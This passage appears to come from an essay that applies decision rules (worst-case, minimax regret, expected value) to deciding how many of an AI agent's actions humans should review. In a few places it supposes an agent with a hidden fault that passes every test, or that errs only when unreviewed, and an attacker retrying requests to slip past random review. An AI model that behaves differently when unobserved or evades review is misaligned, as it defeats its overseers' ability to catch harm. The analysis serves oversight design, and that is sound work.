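The worst-case rule responds to changes in what an agent can do. If the deployer limits the agent's permissions or keeps backups, so that a harmful action costs at most $100, an unsupervised action costs at most $1 on average and the deployer can stop reviewing. A deployer who strictly follows Wald's rule should spend money on containment rather than tests.

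### The worst case of supervision

The costs so far are for reviewers who catch every error. A deployer who is unsure of the miss rate m must also consider its worst value. Suppose it could be as high as 86.4%, a figure from research on reviewers. At an error rate of 1%, a reviewed action then costs $2 + 0.864 × $10 = $10.64.

| Highest possible miss rate | Worst cost, reviewed | Worst cost, unsupervised | Choice under the worst-case rule |
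|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2.00 | $10 | Review everything |
| 50% | $7.00 | $10 | Review everything |
| 79% | $9.90 | $10 | Review everything |
| 86.4% | $10.64 | $10 | Review nothing |

The recommendation reverses at 80%. Review would save up to $8 if reviewers caught every harmful action, but that possibility doesn't affect the recommendation.

Uncertainty about the miss rate also changes how the theorem applies. Reviewing everything no longer meets the second condition, because its worst cost of $10.64 arises only when leaving actions unsupervised would be better. Leaving everything unsupervised now meets both conditions if it takes the place of the status quo. Its worst cost of $10 can occur when reviewers miss so much that review would cost more. The deployer should therefore never review, even after trials in which the reviewers caught nearly everything.

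In practice, the deployer should measure the miss rate and use the resulting upper bound for m as well. A small experiment may be enough. If reviewers caught at least five of ten harmful actions planted among their ordinary work, and the catches were independent, the 95% upper bound on their miss rate would be below 80%, and review would again have the lower worst case.

The calculation also assumes that the worst error rate and the worst miss rate can occur together, which they may not. Reviewers who find one harmful action in every hundred might stay more alert than those who find one in every two thousand. If the miss rate could reach 86.4% only when errors were rare, and never exceeded 50% when p was 1%, the worst cost of review would be about $7. A deployer who treats the two ranges as independent may decide against review because of a combination that can't happen.

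Delay can reverse the recommendation even if reviewers make no mistakes. Suppose an agent disconnects infected computers from a company's network, and the infection may spread while the agent waits for approval. If waiting adds an average loss of between $0 and $9 per action (again an illustrative figure), the worst cost of a reviewed action is $11, compared with $10 for an unsupervised one, so the deployer should let the agent act at once. Sunstein makes the same point about regulators, who might prefer to wait for more data early in a pandemic even though the delay could cause many deaths.

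According to Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, one standard criticism of strong precautionary principles is that they overlook the risks every policy carries. Wald's rule avoids this mistake if the deployer examines both options equally carefully. But a deployer who spends months listing what an agent could do wrong, and only an afternoon on what could go wrong with the reviewers, is likely to choose review partly because of that difference in effort.

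## The minimax-regret rule

When a review costs $9.90, a deployer following the worst-case rule may waste $9.40 per action to avoid losing 10 cents. These amounts are the largest regrets of reviewing everything and of reviewing nothing, respectively. Savage's minimax-regret rule minimizes the largest regret, so a deployer following it would review hardly any actions.

Regret also leaves out any loss that the deployer would suffer whatever it chose. Anderson and Zachary (2022) point out in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* that one disastrous scenario can settle a worst-case decision even if all the options do almost equally badly in it. They compared the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, in which losses ranged from 0 to 1. The average loss was 0.329 under the minimax-regret rule and 0.343 under the worst-case rule. This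 advantage is modest, and it may not carry over to real problems, which aren't random.

### How the rule divides the actions

Take the original example again, with a $2 review, $1,000 of harm, perfect reviewers and an error rate between 0.05% and 1% (the dollar figures are illustrative, here and below). Suppose the deployer leaves a share u of the actions unsupervised. If p turns out to be above the break-even rate, it should have reviewed everything, and its regret per action is u(pH − r). If p is below the break-even rate, it should have reviewed nothing, and its regret is (1 − u)(r − pH). These are largest at the two ends of the range:

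- at 1%, the regret is 8u
- at 0.05%, the regret is 1.5(1 − u)

Raising u increases one regret and reduces the other, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. Setting 8u = 1.5(1 − u) gives u = 1.5/9.5, or about 16%. The largest regret is then $1.26 per action, compared with $1.50 for reviewing everything and $8 for reviewing nothing.

Manski gives the general result for two options. Let A be the most that review could save compared with no review, and B the most that leaving actions unsupervised could save compared with review. The unsupervised share is B/(A + B), and the largest regret is AB/(A + B). If either option could turn out better, A and B are both positive, so the rule reviews some actions and leaves the rest unsupervised. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) states that, in problems with missing data, the rule likewise gives everyone the same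 treatment only if that treatment dominates the other.

In the model used here, A = (1 − m)H(p_high − p*) and B = (1 − m)H(p* − p_low). The factor (1 − m)H cancels, leaving

u = (p* − p_low) / (p_high − p_low)

The unsupervised share is simply how far along the range the break-even rate lies. In the running example that is 0.15/0.95, which is again 16%. Applied to the other cases so far, the formula gives very different shares:

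| Case | Range of error rates | Break-even rate | Unsupervised share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.05% to 1% | 0.2% | 16% |
| Review costs $9.90 | 0.05% to 1% | 0.99% | 99% |
| Unchecked actions err at most ten times as often | 0.07% to 0.37% | 0.2% | 43% |
| No assumption about unchecked actions | 0.07% to 30.07% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Irreversible action, H = $100,000 | 0.0005% to 1% | 0.002% | 0.15% |

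The rule also reacts more smoothly than the worst-case rule to doubts about the reviewers. Suppose the miss rate could be anything from 0 to 86.4%, which was enough to reverse the worst-case recommendation. Review might still save $8 per action if reviewers catch everything and p is 1%, or waste $1.93 if they miss 86.4% and p is 0.05%. The unsupervised share rises only from 16% to 1.93/(8 + 1.93), or 19%.

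The recommendation still depends only on the ends of the range of error rates. Anderson and Zachary prove that when a planner has n quantities to set, and the costs are suitably well behaved, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer. A deployer setting one share therefore needs only two error rates. If p_high were 2% instead of 1%, the share would fall from 16% to 8%. Planners like the rule because it doesn't require probabilities, but Anderson and Zachary say it may just replace arbitrary probabilities with an arbitrary choice of scenarios.

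Some deployers can't split, perhaps because the software has one switch for everything. Under the minimax-regret rule, they choose the option with the smaller maximum regret, which is full review in the running example. *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) frames this kind of choice as comparing the midpoint of the range with a threshold. The midpoint here is 0.525%, well above the break-even rate of 0.2%.

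### Leaving a random 16% unreviewed

A deployer with 10,000 similar actions can carry out a 16% share by leaving 1,579 of them unsupervised and reviewing the rest. A deployer with a single decision to make can use a lottery that gives "unsupervised" a 16% chance. Manski notes that the mathematics is the same for both, but the possible outcomes are quite different. If p is 1%, dividing the actions costs about $12,600 more than reviewing all of them. A company that instead uses one lottery to choose the setting for all 10,000 actions has the same average regret, but it will either have no regret or, 16% of the time, lose an extra $80,000.

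Dividing the actions is therefore the more attractive version, and it works as a hedge. It costs $12,600 more than the best choice at either end of the range and less in between, while full review could cost $15,000 more.

Still, skipping reviews at random is strange. The 1,579 unreviewed actions save $3,158 in review costs, but at an error rate of 1%, about 16 of them do harm, at a total cost of nearly $15,800. A customer harmed by one of them may ask why nobody checked it. The deployer would have to answer that it couldn't distinguish the action from those it did check, and chose at random which to leave unreviewed. An attacker who can keep retrying a malicious request would also need only about six attempts, on average, to get one through without review, unless the reviewers noticed the earlier attempts and reacted.

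The lottery is less strange if the deployer sorts the AI's actions first, because Manski's result concerns cases that look identical to the decision-maker. If payments are more dangerous than file edits, the deployer should calculate a separate share for each and use the lottery only among actions it can't tell apart. In medicine, splitting patients between two treatments also shows which one works. That argument is weaker here, because competent reviewers already find out which actions would have been harmful.

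We can also judge the split by asking what beliefs would justify doing without it. Suppose the deployer thinks the error rate is either 0.05% or 1%. Review is cheaper on average if the chance of the higher rate is above 15.8%, and leaving actions unsupervised is cheaper if it is below. This threshold equals the unsupervised share because both calculations balance a possible $8 against a possible $1.50. So the split suits a deployer who can't say which side of the threshold the chance falls on, while one who can should review everything if it is above and nothing if it is below.

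The case for splitting is reasonable for large numbers of low-cost, reversible actions. It is very weak for the irreversible action in the table, where a deployer should review every instance. Leaving 0.15% of those actions unreviewed lowers the largest regret by only about a fifth of a cent, from $1.50 to just under $1.498, but it lets 15 in every 10,000 run with no check, and each of those could cost $100,000.

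### Using test results

Test results can change the decision under the minimax-regret rule, but not under the worst-case rule. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) explains that a testing policy's regret is the chance that it leads to the wrong choice multiplied by the resulting loss. The deployer can therefore use regret to compare pass marks.

Suppose it runs 1,500 test actions that resemble real use, and stops reviewing if no more than a certain number turn out to be harmful. Leaving aside the cost of the test, the largest average regrets per action are:

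| Harmful actions allowed | Regret from reviewing a good agent | Regret from trusting a bad agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 cents | 1 cent |
| 1 | 44 cents | 6 cents |
| 2 | 22 cents | 17 cents |
| 3 | 10 cents | 35 cents |

Allowing two harmful actions minimizes the largest regret, at 22 cents. Without a test, the deployer could not get the largest regret below $1.26. The upper-bound rule with 95% confidence corresponds to the first row. It is so strict about trusting bad agents that the deployer often reviews good ones, and its largest regret is nearly four times as high as when two harmful actions are allowed.

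That example needed no splitting because enough testing would reveal the error rate. That changes when the error rate is only partially identified. *Econometrics For Decision Making* uses an example from an earlier study of young male offenders in Utah. Judges confined 11% of them, and 23% of that group committed no new offence within two years. Of the 89% who weren't confined, 41% committed no new offence. Nobody knows how either group would have done with the other sentence. Without assumptions, the share committing no new offence could be anywhere from about 3% to 92% if everyone were confined, and from 36% to 47% if nobody were.

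If the state must treat everyone alike, confinement has the smaller maximum regret, 0.45 compared with 0.55, despite its worse record. If the state can divide offenders between the two treatments, the rule confines 55% of them. Confinement does well mainly because so few offenders received it that its success rate could be almost anything. The rule gives a possible benefit as much weight as an equally large possible harm, so it can favor an option that hardly anyone has tried over one with a solid record. This is a concern when comparing a new autonomy level with a familiar one.

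This example assumes that the planner knows the whole population's figures. A planner with only a random sample can use the share estimated from it instead. Manski proved that in this kind of problem the largest regret is then no higher than with full knowledge of the population, even if the sample is small. The estimated share is correct on average, and average regret is linear in the share, so the errors cancel. But the proof requires the estimated share to stay between 0 and 1. It always does in the Utah problem, whereas a deployer who happened to see several errors could get a negative estimate.

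Montiel Olea and colleagues study a policymaker who has estimates of a policy's effect in other countries. The effect at home may differ from the effect in the most similar country by at most a known amount, k. If k is less than about 1.25 standard errors of that country's estimate, there is a single best rule, which adopts the policy for everyone or for nobody. If k is larger, no simple cutoff is optimal. Infinitely many rules then minimize the largest regret, and some of them lead to different decisions.

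In an example from Montiel Olea and colleagues, k is 18.75 and the standard error is 3.9. If the estimated effect is 20, a rule that Jörg Stoye derived in 2012 gives the policy to 92% of the population, while the newer rule from Montiel Olea and colleagues gives it to everybody. They suggest using whichever rule splits the population least often, since policymakers may dislike splitting. This seems sensible, but it adds a preference that isn't part of the minimax-regret rule.

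More data reduces the standard error but does not change k. A deployer who keeps collecting logs without checking new kinds of action therefore eventually reaches the situation where splitting is optimal. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) extends the theory to large samples, including problems where some recorded outcomes are wrong.

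Splitting can also make sense without any ambiguity. In *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu, 2024), the planner minimizes average squared regret, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily. Suppose a new treatment has 100 successes and 99 failures in a trial, and the old treatment succeeds half the time. A planner minimizing average regret gives everyone the new treatment, but would give it to nobody if one success had been a failure. Under squared regret, the planner gives it to 54% of people, or 46% if that one outcome changes. The share rises steadily as the evidence for the new treatment improves, much like a gradual rollout. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) finds that the splitting persists when the effect is only partially identified.

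In one simulation by Kitagawa and colleagues, this protection raised average regret from 0.16 under the all-or-nothing rule to 0.21 under their rule. Their rule had only a 1.4% chance of a regret above 0.95, while the all-or-nothing rule had a 16% chance of the largest possible regret, 1.

Squaring the regrets also makes the two ways of carrying out a 16% share give different results. A deployer who divides many actions still leaves 16% unsupervised, because squaring both sides of 8u = 1.5(1 − u) doesn't change the solution. A deployer who uses one lottery to decide for all actions now solves 64u = 2.25(1 − u), which lowers the chance of "unsupervised" to 3.4%. This fits the intuition that letting one draw decide the whole deployment is riskier than leaving 16% of the actions unreviewed.

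Regret-minimizers can learn slowly when they don't know how reliable their data are. *Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) considers someone who tries to answer a yes-or-no question from a series of equally reliable clues, but doesn't know how reliable the clues are. The person chooses a way of forming beliefs that minimizes their largest regret relative to someone who knows the clues' reliability. With n clues, the informed person's error shrinks at least as fast as e^(−Dn), where the constant D depends on that reliability. The regret-minimizer's error shrinks like e^(−C√n), where the constant C also depends on it. When n is large, the regret-minimizer needs four times as many clues to double the exponent.

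The delay comes from guarding against the possibility that the clues are almost worthless. With enough data, the regret-minimizer always draws weaker conclusions than the evidence supports, but eventually reaches the right answer if the clues are at all informative. If the clues could be less reliable the more of them there were, some regret would remain even with unlimited data. A deployer is in a similar position when judging whether an agent is safe from tests of doubtful relevance to real use. However, Che and colleagues study beliefs that have to work for many possible decisions, so their rates don't apply directly to a single choice between review and no review.

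### An option that changes the choice without being chosen

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised the main objection to minimax regret in 1954. Adding an option can change which of the original options the rule selects, even if the new one isn't chosen.

Suppose the deployer must choose one setting for all actions, at first either no review or full review. The vendor then adds a riskier mode with no review and wider permissions for the agent. The agent gets more done in this mode, so the deployer gains $6.50 per action (a loss of −$6.50) if errors are rare. If errors are common, the deployer loses $30.

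| Setting | Loss at 0.05% | Loss at 1% | Largest regret without the riskier mode | Largest regret with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0.50 | $10 | $8 | $8 |
| Full review | $2 | $2 | $1.50 | $8.50 |
| Riskier mode | −$6.50 | $30 | Not available | $28 |

Adding the third, riskier mode switches the deployer's choice from full review to no review. The riskier mode is much too dangerous to be chosen itself, but it is the best option at the low error rate, so it raises full review's regret there to $8.50. The largest regret of no review stays at $8. The choice changes even though full review and no review are the same as before and the deployer has learned nothing about the error rate.

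A deployer that can split its actions between modes responds differently, minimizing its largest regret by using the riskier mode for 23% of actions and full review for the other 77%. This isn't an example of Chernoff's problem, because the deployer uses the new mode, but it may not reassure anyone who thought that mode was too dangerous.

Anderson and Zachary show that the rule is easy to manipulate. If an option is strictly the best in at least one scenario, someone can always add another option that makes the rule choose the first one. Britain's National Grid has used minimax regret to help decide which network projects to start, and Anderson and Zachary warn that firms could manipulate such decisions through the projects they propose. A vendor who wants customers to turn off review could likewise add a tempting but reckless setting. The rule can also produce cycles when options are compared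 in pairs, ranking y above x, z above y and x above z.

Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, replies that Chernoff gave no argument beyond his feeling that a reasonable rule wouldn't behave this way, and never showed that behaving this way leads to worse results. He argues that a decision-maker wants to do well in the choice it actually faces, so what it would have chosen from a different menu doesn't matter. Manski calls this principle "respect for actuality". He rejects the usual argument for consistent pairwise preferences on the same grounds.

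This is a good reply when nature fixes the options, as with the crops that will grow in a farmer's field. It is less convincing for software settings, because the deployer has to decide what counts as an option. If the deployer would never use the riskier mode, its actual choice is the same whether or not it lists that mode. Yet the rule selects full review if the mode is left off the list and no review if it is included.

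*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) sets out a weaker condition that minimax regret does satisfy: an option that is never strictly the best in any state can't affect the choice among the others. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that this rules out the decoy effect, in which a clearly inferior product makes a similar one look better. The vendor's new mode can therefore change the choice only if it is strictly the best at some error rate. Even then, the deployer wouldn't have used the riskier mode, so caution doesn't deprive it of that mode's advantage. This answers the argument that the new mode should affect the decision because it shows that caution gives up more than the deployer thought.

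To repair the rule, Anderson and Zachary suggest comparing each option with the median option in each scenario instead of the best, so that adding an extreme option has less influence. This prevents the general trick of adding options to make any chosen one win, but the deployer in the example above would still switch from full review to no review. Nordbrock's *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion* (1974) offers an iterated version that satisfies eight conditions for a rational rule, though only in a restricted class of problems.

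Anderson and Zachary also prove that no regret-based rule can fully avoid letting a third option affect the ranking of two others without using something like probabilities. Their proof covers rules that score each option by a continuous function of its regrets, where more regret never improves the score. Any such rule whose ranking of two options never depends on a third must be equivalent to minimizing expected cost under some fixed set of probabilities.

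## The expected-value rule

The expected-value rule picks the option with the lowest average loss under the deployer's prior on the error rate. Most of the dispute about the rule concerns where that prior comes from.

In the shared model the calculation is short. Let μ be the mean of the prior. For any unsupervised share u, the loss is a straight line in p, so the average loss is simply the loss at the average error rate:

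E[L(u, p)] = u·μH + (1 − u)(r + mμH)

The deployer therefore acts as if the error rate were known to be μ, reviewing nothing if μ is below the break-even rate and everything if it is above. In the running example, a review costs $2, an error causes $1,000 of harm and reviewers are perfect, so the break-even rate is 0.2% (all dollar figures in the examples are illustrative). A uniform prior between 0.05% and 1% has a mean of 0.525%, so an unsupervised action costs $5.25 on average and the deployer reviews everything. Under a prior with a mean of 0.15%, it costs $1.50 and the deployer reviews nothing. Only the prior's mean affects this choice, so a deployer who is certain that the rate is 0.15% makes the same choice as one who believes there is a 10.5% chance that it is 1% and otherwise expects 0.05%.

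An error in the mean is often harmless. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) proves that, for agents' recurring decisions with linear costs, a wrong probability costs nothing unless a decision threshold lies between it and the right one. A mean of 0.3% that should have been 0.9% leads to the same choice, but a mean of 0.15% that should have been 0.25% costs 50 cents per action because a threshold lies between the two values.

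The all-or-nothing answer depends on the loss also being linear in u. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) drops that assumption by letting unreviewed errors spread into later unreviewed actions, so the harm per action grows with the unsupervised share. In its illustration, the best unsupervised share is 78% if the expected harm from an unreviewed action starts at about a third of the review cost, and 8% if it starts at 80%.

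A deployer with a separate estimate for each action can also review only some actions. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the rule that an agent should act alone only if its chance of being right is at least one minus the ratio of the review cost to the error cost. In the running example, this threshold is 99.8%, the same dividing line as before. Expected cost rises if the agent systematically overestimates or underestimates its chance of being right.

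### Learning from clean actions

After seeing some test results, a Bayesian deployer uses Bayes' theorem to update the prior to a posterior distribution, then compares the posterior mean with the break-even rate. Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, proves that choosing the best option for each result as it arrives also minimizes the average loss over all results, so the deployer would gain nothing by planning for every possible result in advance.

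The beta distribution makes the updating easy. A Beta(a, b) prior has mean a/(a + b), and each harmful action adds one to a, while each harmless action adds one to b. Take a Beta(1, 99) prior, which has a mean of 1% and allows any error rate between 0 and 100%. After n reviewed actions with no harmful one among them, the mean is

1 / (100 + n)

The expected probability of harm falls below 0.2% once there have been more than 400 clean actions, whereas the upper-bound rule requires about 1,500. If one action is harmful, the expected-value rule requires more than 900 actions in total, and the upper-bound rule requires nearly 2,400.

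The prior explains little of this gap. A deployer with the same prior who insisted on a 95% probability that p is below 0.2% would need about 1,400 clean actions. The expected-value rule needs fewer because it balances both kinds of mistake. Just after 400 clean actions, leaving actions unsupervised has a 37% chance of losing money (if p is above 0.2%) and a 63% chance of saving it (if p is below 0.2%). The average loss in the first case is about $2 per action and the average saving in the second is about $1.16, so the two roughly cancel when weighted by their probabilities.

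How fast the deployer learns depends on how firmly it held its prior:

| Prior | Mean | Clean actions needed to stop reviewing |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 1% | More than 40 |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | More than 400 |
| Beta(10, 990) | 1% | More than 4,000 |

All three deployers start by reviewing everything, but one of them needs a hundred times as much evidence as another before it stops.

### A fault that tests can't reveal

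Now suppose the deployer assigns a 1% probability to a hidden fault. An agent with the fault passes every test but errs half the time in use. The other 99% of the prior is Beta(1, 99), as before. The fault alone adds 0.01 × 50% = 0.5 percentage points to the mean error rate, two and a half times the break-even rate. The deployer would therefore review everything even if it expected no errors from an agent without the fault.

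Tests can't remove those 0.5 points, and with this prior, clean tests add to them. A faulty agent is certain to pass, while an ordinary one might fail, so each clean test slightly raises the probability of the fault. After 400 clean tests, that probability has risen from 1% to 4.8%, and the mean error rate from about 1.5% to 2.6%. If the deployer were already nearly sure that an ordinary agent would pass, the fault's probability would stay close to 1%, which is still far too high. By contrast, the upper-bound rule would approve the agent after 1,500 clean tests.

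So the deployer keeps reviewing, as it would under the worst-case rule. That rule requires review however unlikely the fault is, whereas the expected-value rule's decision depends on the fault's probability. Under the Beta(1, 99) prior, clean tests can bring the mean below 0.2% only if the deployer initially thinks the fault less likely than about one in 5,000. Hardly anyone could say whether a new model's chance of such a fault is one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of standard Bayesian analysis, which can be highly sensitive to the prior when the data can't resolve part of the uncertainty.

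Reviewing an agent's live actions can help where tests don't. If a faulty agent also errs on half of the live actions that someone reviews, ten reviewed actions without an error reduce the probability of the fault to about one in 100,000. A fault that appears only when nobody is reviewing is harder to deal with, because the deployer could discover it only by taking the risk of letting the agent act without review.

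### Savage's axioms

Leonard Savage, who proposed minimax regret in 1951, published the best-known argument for the expected-value rule three years later. He started from conditions that a rational person's preferences should meet. Put in a deployer's terms, they are roughly:

1. The deployer can rank any two options, and the rankings never run in a circle.
2. If two options have the same result in some states, those states don't affect which is better. This is known as the sure-thing principle.
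3. A smaller loss is better than a larger one, whichever state is true.
4. Which of two events the deployer would rather bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize.
5. The deployer isn't indifferent between all outcomes, and it can divide the possible states as finely as the proof requires.

Savage proved that anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if they had a single probability distribution over the states and maximized expected utility. Utility need not be proportional to money, so a deployer can meet the conditions and still treat one very large loss as worse than many small losses with the same total.

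The other two rules each violate one of the conditions. Suppose two settings both cost $50 if the network is already infected, but if it isn't, one costs $1 and the other $5. The worst-case rule treats them as equally good because both have a worst case of $50, although the sure-thing principle requires the deployer to ignore that shared cost. Minimax regret violates the first condition when it produces cycles. Baccelli and Hartmann show in *The Sure-Thing Principle* (2023) that the second and third conditions are each equivalent to a form of dominance, so they are harder to dismiss as a matter of taste.

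Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, object that these conditions only require consistency. Someone can satisfy all of them while giving zero probability to smoking being harmful, and so ignoring all evidence that it is. Gilboa and colleagues think rational beliefs also need some justification. Their example is a health official deciding whether to add a vaccine to the standard set for newborns. The vaccine will prevent some deaths and may cause others, and nobody knows the probabilities. They argue that the official would be irrational to choose a prior arbitrarily and act on it.

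Gilboa and colleagues would rather give up the first condition and leave some options unranked, or give up the second and allow for caution. In practice, the official would fall back on a default or plan for the worst case. They concede that neither is perfectly rational, and suggest some situations may have no perfectly rational choice. This seems right about the vaccine, and it also describes a deployer with a new kind of agent and no relevant records, whose natural default is to keep reviewing.

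Another objection is that Savage's states must specify what would happen under every option, although the decision-maker sees the result of only one. This objection is weaker for an AI deployer, because a competent reviewer can usually tell what a blocked action would have done. It still applies to faults that appear only when the AI acts without review.

Bayesians reply that giving up the sure-thing principle causes worse problems when people make decisions in sequence. In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) consider people who avoid ambiguity as Ellsberg's bettors do. In one example, a person can pay for a prize that depends on some event, then learns that the event hasn't happened and has to choose between two further bets. An ambiguity-averse person who sticks to a consistent plan may choose one bet if they paid for the prize and the other if they didn't,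 even though the prize can no longer be won. Other ambiguity-averse people would refuse free information or choose dominated options.

Siniscalchi answered in *Two out of three ain't bad* (2009) that refusing information can be a reasonable trade-off. A person who expects new information to change how they judge the options may prefer to commit to a plan without it. That explains the behaviour, but it would be an odd reason for a deployer to turn down free test results.

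Al-Najjar and Weinstein's criticism of alternatives to the expected-value rule explicitly excludes minimax regret and the approach that leaves some options unranked. They also accept that avoiding ambiguity is sensible when an opponent, such as an attacker, can manipulate the odds.

### Wald's complete class theorem

Another argument for priors comes from Wald, whose name is usually attached to the worst-case rule. His complete class theorem doesn't require any of Savage's conditions on preferences. In the version that Rougier proves, the premises are:

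1. The deployer judges a policy by its average loss at each possible error rate.
2. The deployer never uses a dominated policy.
3. There are finitely many possible error rates, and the deployer may choose between policies at random.

So the acceptable policies are exactly those that minimize average loss under some prior that gives every error rate a positive probability. Similar results hold for infinitely many error rates under additional technical conditions.

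With two possible error rates, the proof can be drawn as a graph. Each policy is a point, with its loss at 0.05% on the horizontal axis and its loss at 1% on the vertical axis. No review is at ($0.50, $10), full review is at ($2, $2), and the policies that split the actions between the two lie on the line segment between those points. The undominated policies are those on the lower-left edge of the set. Each point on that edge has a downward-sloping line that touches the set there without crossing it, and the line's slope gives the odds in a prior for which that policy is best. Here the slope corresponds to the 15.8% chance of the higher error rate at which every split is equally good, including the one that minimax regret selects.

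This argument supports the expected-value rule much less than it appears to, because other rules can pass the same test. Full review, the worst-case choice, passes because many priors favor it. The upper-bound rule also passes in this setting. A deployer who runs 1,500 tests and stops reviewing only if all of them are clean makes the same decisions as a Bayesian with a Beta(3, 97) prior, whose mean is 3%. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* similarly finds that, under minimax regret, later choices that stay consistent with the original plan can be explained as updating a "least favorable" prior, the one that maximizes average regret.

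The theorem therefore gives a deployer good reason to avoid policies that no prior could justify, but no reason to write down a prior first, and it doesn't help with choosing one. Rougier adds that a Bayesian policy need not be better than a particular dominated policy at every error rate, so a deployer with a dominated policy may know that a better one exists without knowing which it is.

### Where the prior comes from

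Manski objects mainly to the choice of prior. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) grants that Bayesian decisions may be compelling given a credible prior, but notes that Bayesians have long struggled to explain how to find one. Dominitz and Manski go further, describing a subjective prior on missing data as a form of incredible certitude.

Spreading the probability evenly doesn't solve the problem, because there is more than one way to do it, and a deployer could claim to have assumed nothing in each case. An error rate between 0.05% and 1% means one harmful action in every 100 to 2,000. A deployer who treats all error rates in the range as equally likely gets a mean of 0.525% and reviews everything. If the deployer instead treats every number from 100 to 2,000 as equally likely, the mean is about 0.16% and the deployer reviews nothing.

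Manski (2018), in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, calls contradictory predictions from different assumptions "dueling certitudes". He also discusses why people want a single number, recalling that the econometrician Jerry Hausman once told him that clients need a point estimate and can't be given a range. Manski accepts that acting on one number simplifies a decision, but warns that the decision may be worse if the number isn't credible.

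A Bayesian can fairly answer that a prior isn't a claim to know the error rate. Beta(1, 99) gives some probability to every rate, and a few hundred observations can overturn the initial decision. But the immediate decision depends only on the prior's mean, so a deployer with a very vague prior averaging 0.15% leaves as many actions unsupervised as one who is certain the rate is 0.15%. The vagueness matters only later, when it lets the deployer learn faster from new observations.

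Bayesians can also point out that the deployer has to choose some policy. Anyone who leaves all actions unsupervised is acting as if the mean were below 0.2%, even without a written prior. This doesn't make the prior credible, but it means the deployer needs to judge only which side of 0.2% the mean is on. If every prior that a sensible colleague might propose puts the mean on the same side, Manski's objection makes little practical difference. If the priors disagree, as the two uniform priors do, the expected-value rule's recommendation mostly reflects what the deployer assumed.

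### Estimating the parts of the expected loss

A deployer can make the assumptions easier to check by estimating the parts of the expected loss separately. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, divide it into three factors:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm given failure and automation level) × average severity

In the model used here, the probability of failure is p and the average severity is H. The middle factor is u + (1 − u)m, the share of harmful actions that run because nobody reviewed them or a reviewer missed them. Multiplying the three gives L(u, p) without the cost of review. The method is Bayesian in that it allows updating as incidents accumulate, but Srivastava and Sah provide no empirical estimates.

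Analysts can estimate the probability of failure from tests with known answers, or from logs that include near misses, which are failures someone caught before they took effect. Public incident databases aren't enough, because they over-represent conspicuous events and don't record how many systems ran without incident. Even good logs can miss failures in actions nobody checked, and tests may not reflect real use.

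The middle factor is the most promising to measure. Srivastava and Sah show that, if execution always leads to harm, this factor equals the probability that a failed output is executed. A deployer can therefore study it by examining the system's design, such as how quickly people detect a failure and whether they can override it. For review before action, this means planting harmful actions to measure m. Learning how the factor changes with automation across whole industries would be much harder. Srivastava and Sah suggest collecting more than 500 incidents, at least 75 from systems with little automation, just to detect a threefold difference.

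Severity is easiest to estimate when harm is mainly financial and there are many past cases. Comparing money with injuries or hours of lost service requires a common scale. The factors may also be related, so estimating each one separately and multiplying the averages could give the wrong answer. Systems that are more automated might get more testing, which would lower their failure rate, or handle higher-stakes work, which would raise the severity.

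Srivastava and Sah's case study shows how easily the method can produce false precision. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes after a faulty software release. Srivastava and Sah assume a maximum exposure of $500 million and a 90% chance that a failure would cause harm, and infer that the release had about a 98% chance of failing. This inference treats the actual loss as the average loss over many releases, but a single disaster can't show that failure was nearly certain beforehand.

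Their invented example of a lender is more useful. The lender's AI handles 1,000 credit applications a month and fails on 3% of them, with an average loss of $50,000 when a failure causes harm. Human review cuts the share of failures that get through from 85% to 15%, which reduces the expected monthly loss from $1,275,000 to $225,000. If review costs $100,000 a month, or $100 per application, it is worthwhile at any failure rate above about 0.29%, so it would still be worthwhile if the true rate were a tenth of the lender's 3% estimate.

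## Rules that mix expected value with worst-case caution

In the running example, two uniform priors on the same range of error rates led to opposite decisions. The one with a mean of 0.525% supports full review, and the one with a mean of about 0.16% supports no review. A deployer who finds both priors reasonable can avoid choosing between them by using one of several rules that use probabilities as far as the deployer can defend them and the worst case beyond that. Each rule needs at least one extra parameter, which someone has to choose.

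### The worst average over a set of priors

In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave a foundation for maxmin expected utility. The decision-maker holds a set of priors, calculates each option's average result under every prior in the set, and picks the option whose lowest average is highest. For a deployer who counts losses, this means choosing the unsupervised share u that solves

min over u of [ max over priors in the set of E[L(u, p)] ]

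In the shared model, the average loss depends only on the prior's mean and never falls as that mean rises. The deployer therefore acts as if the error rate were the highest mean of any prior in the set. With the two uniform priors, the highest mean is 0.525%, so the deployer reviews everything. This rule becomes the expected-value rule when the set contains one prior and the worst-case rule when it contains every prior on the range.

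The theory accounts for Ellsberg's bettors. Someone whose priors put the chance of red in the unknown urn anywhere from 40% to 60% values a $100 bet on red at $40, and the same bet on black at $40. Either bet is worth $50 with the urn whose contents are known. Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions include uncertainty aversion, meaning that if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good. Raiffa's coin flip between the two bets is such a mixture, and it is worth $50.

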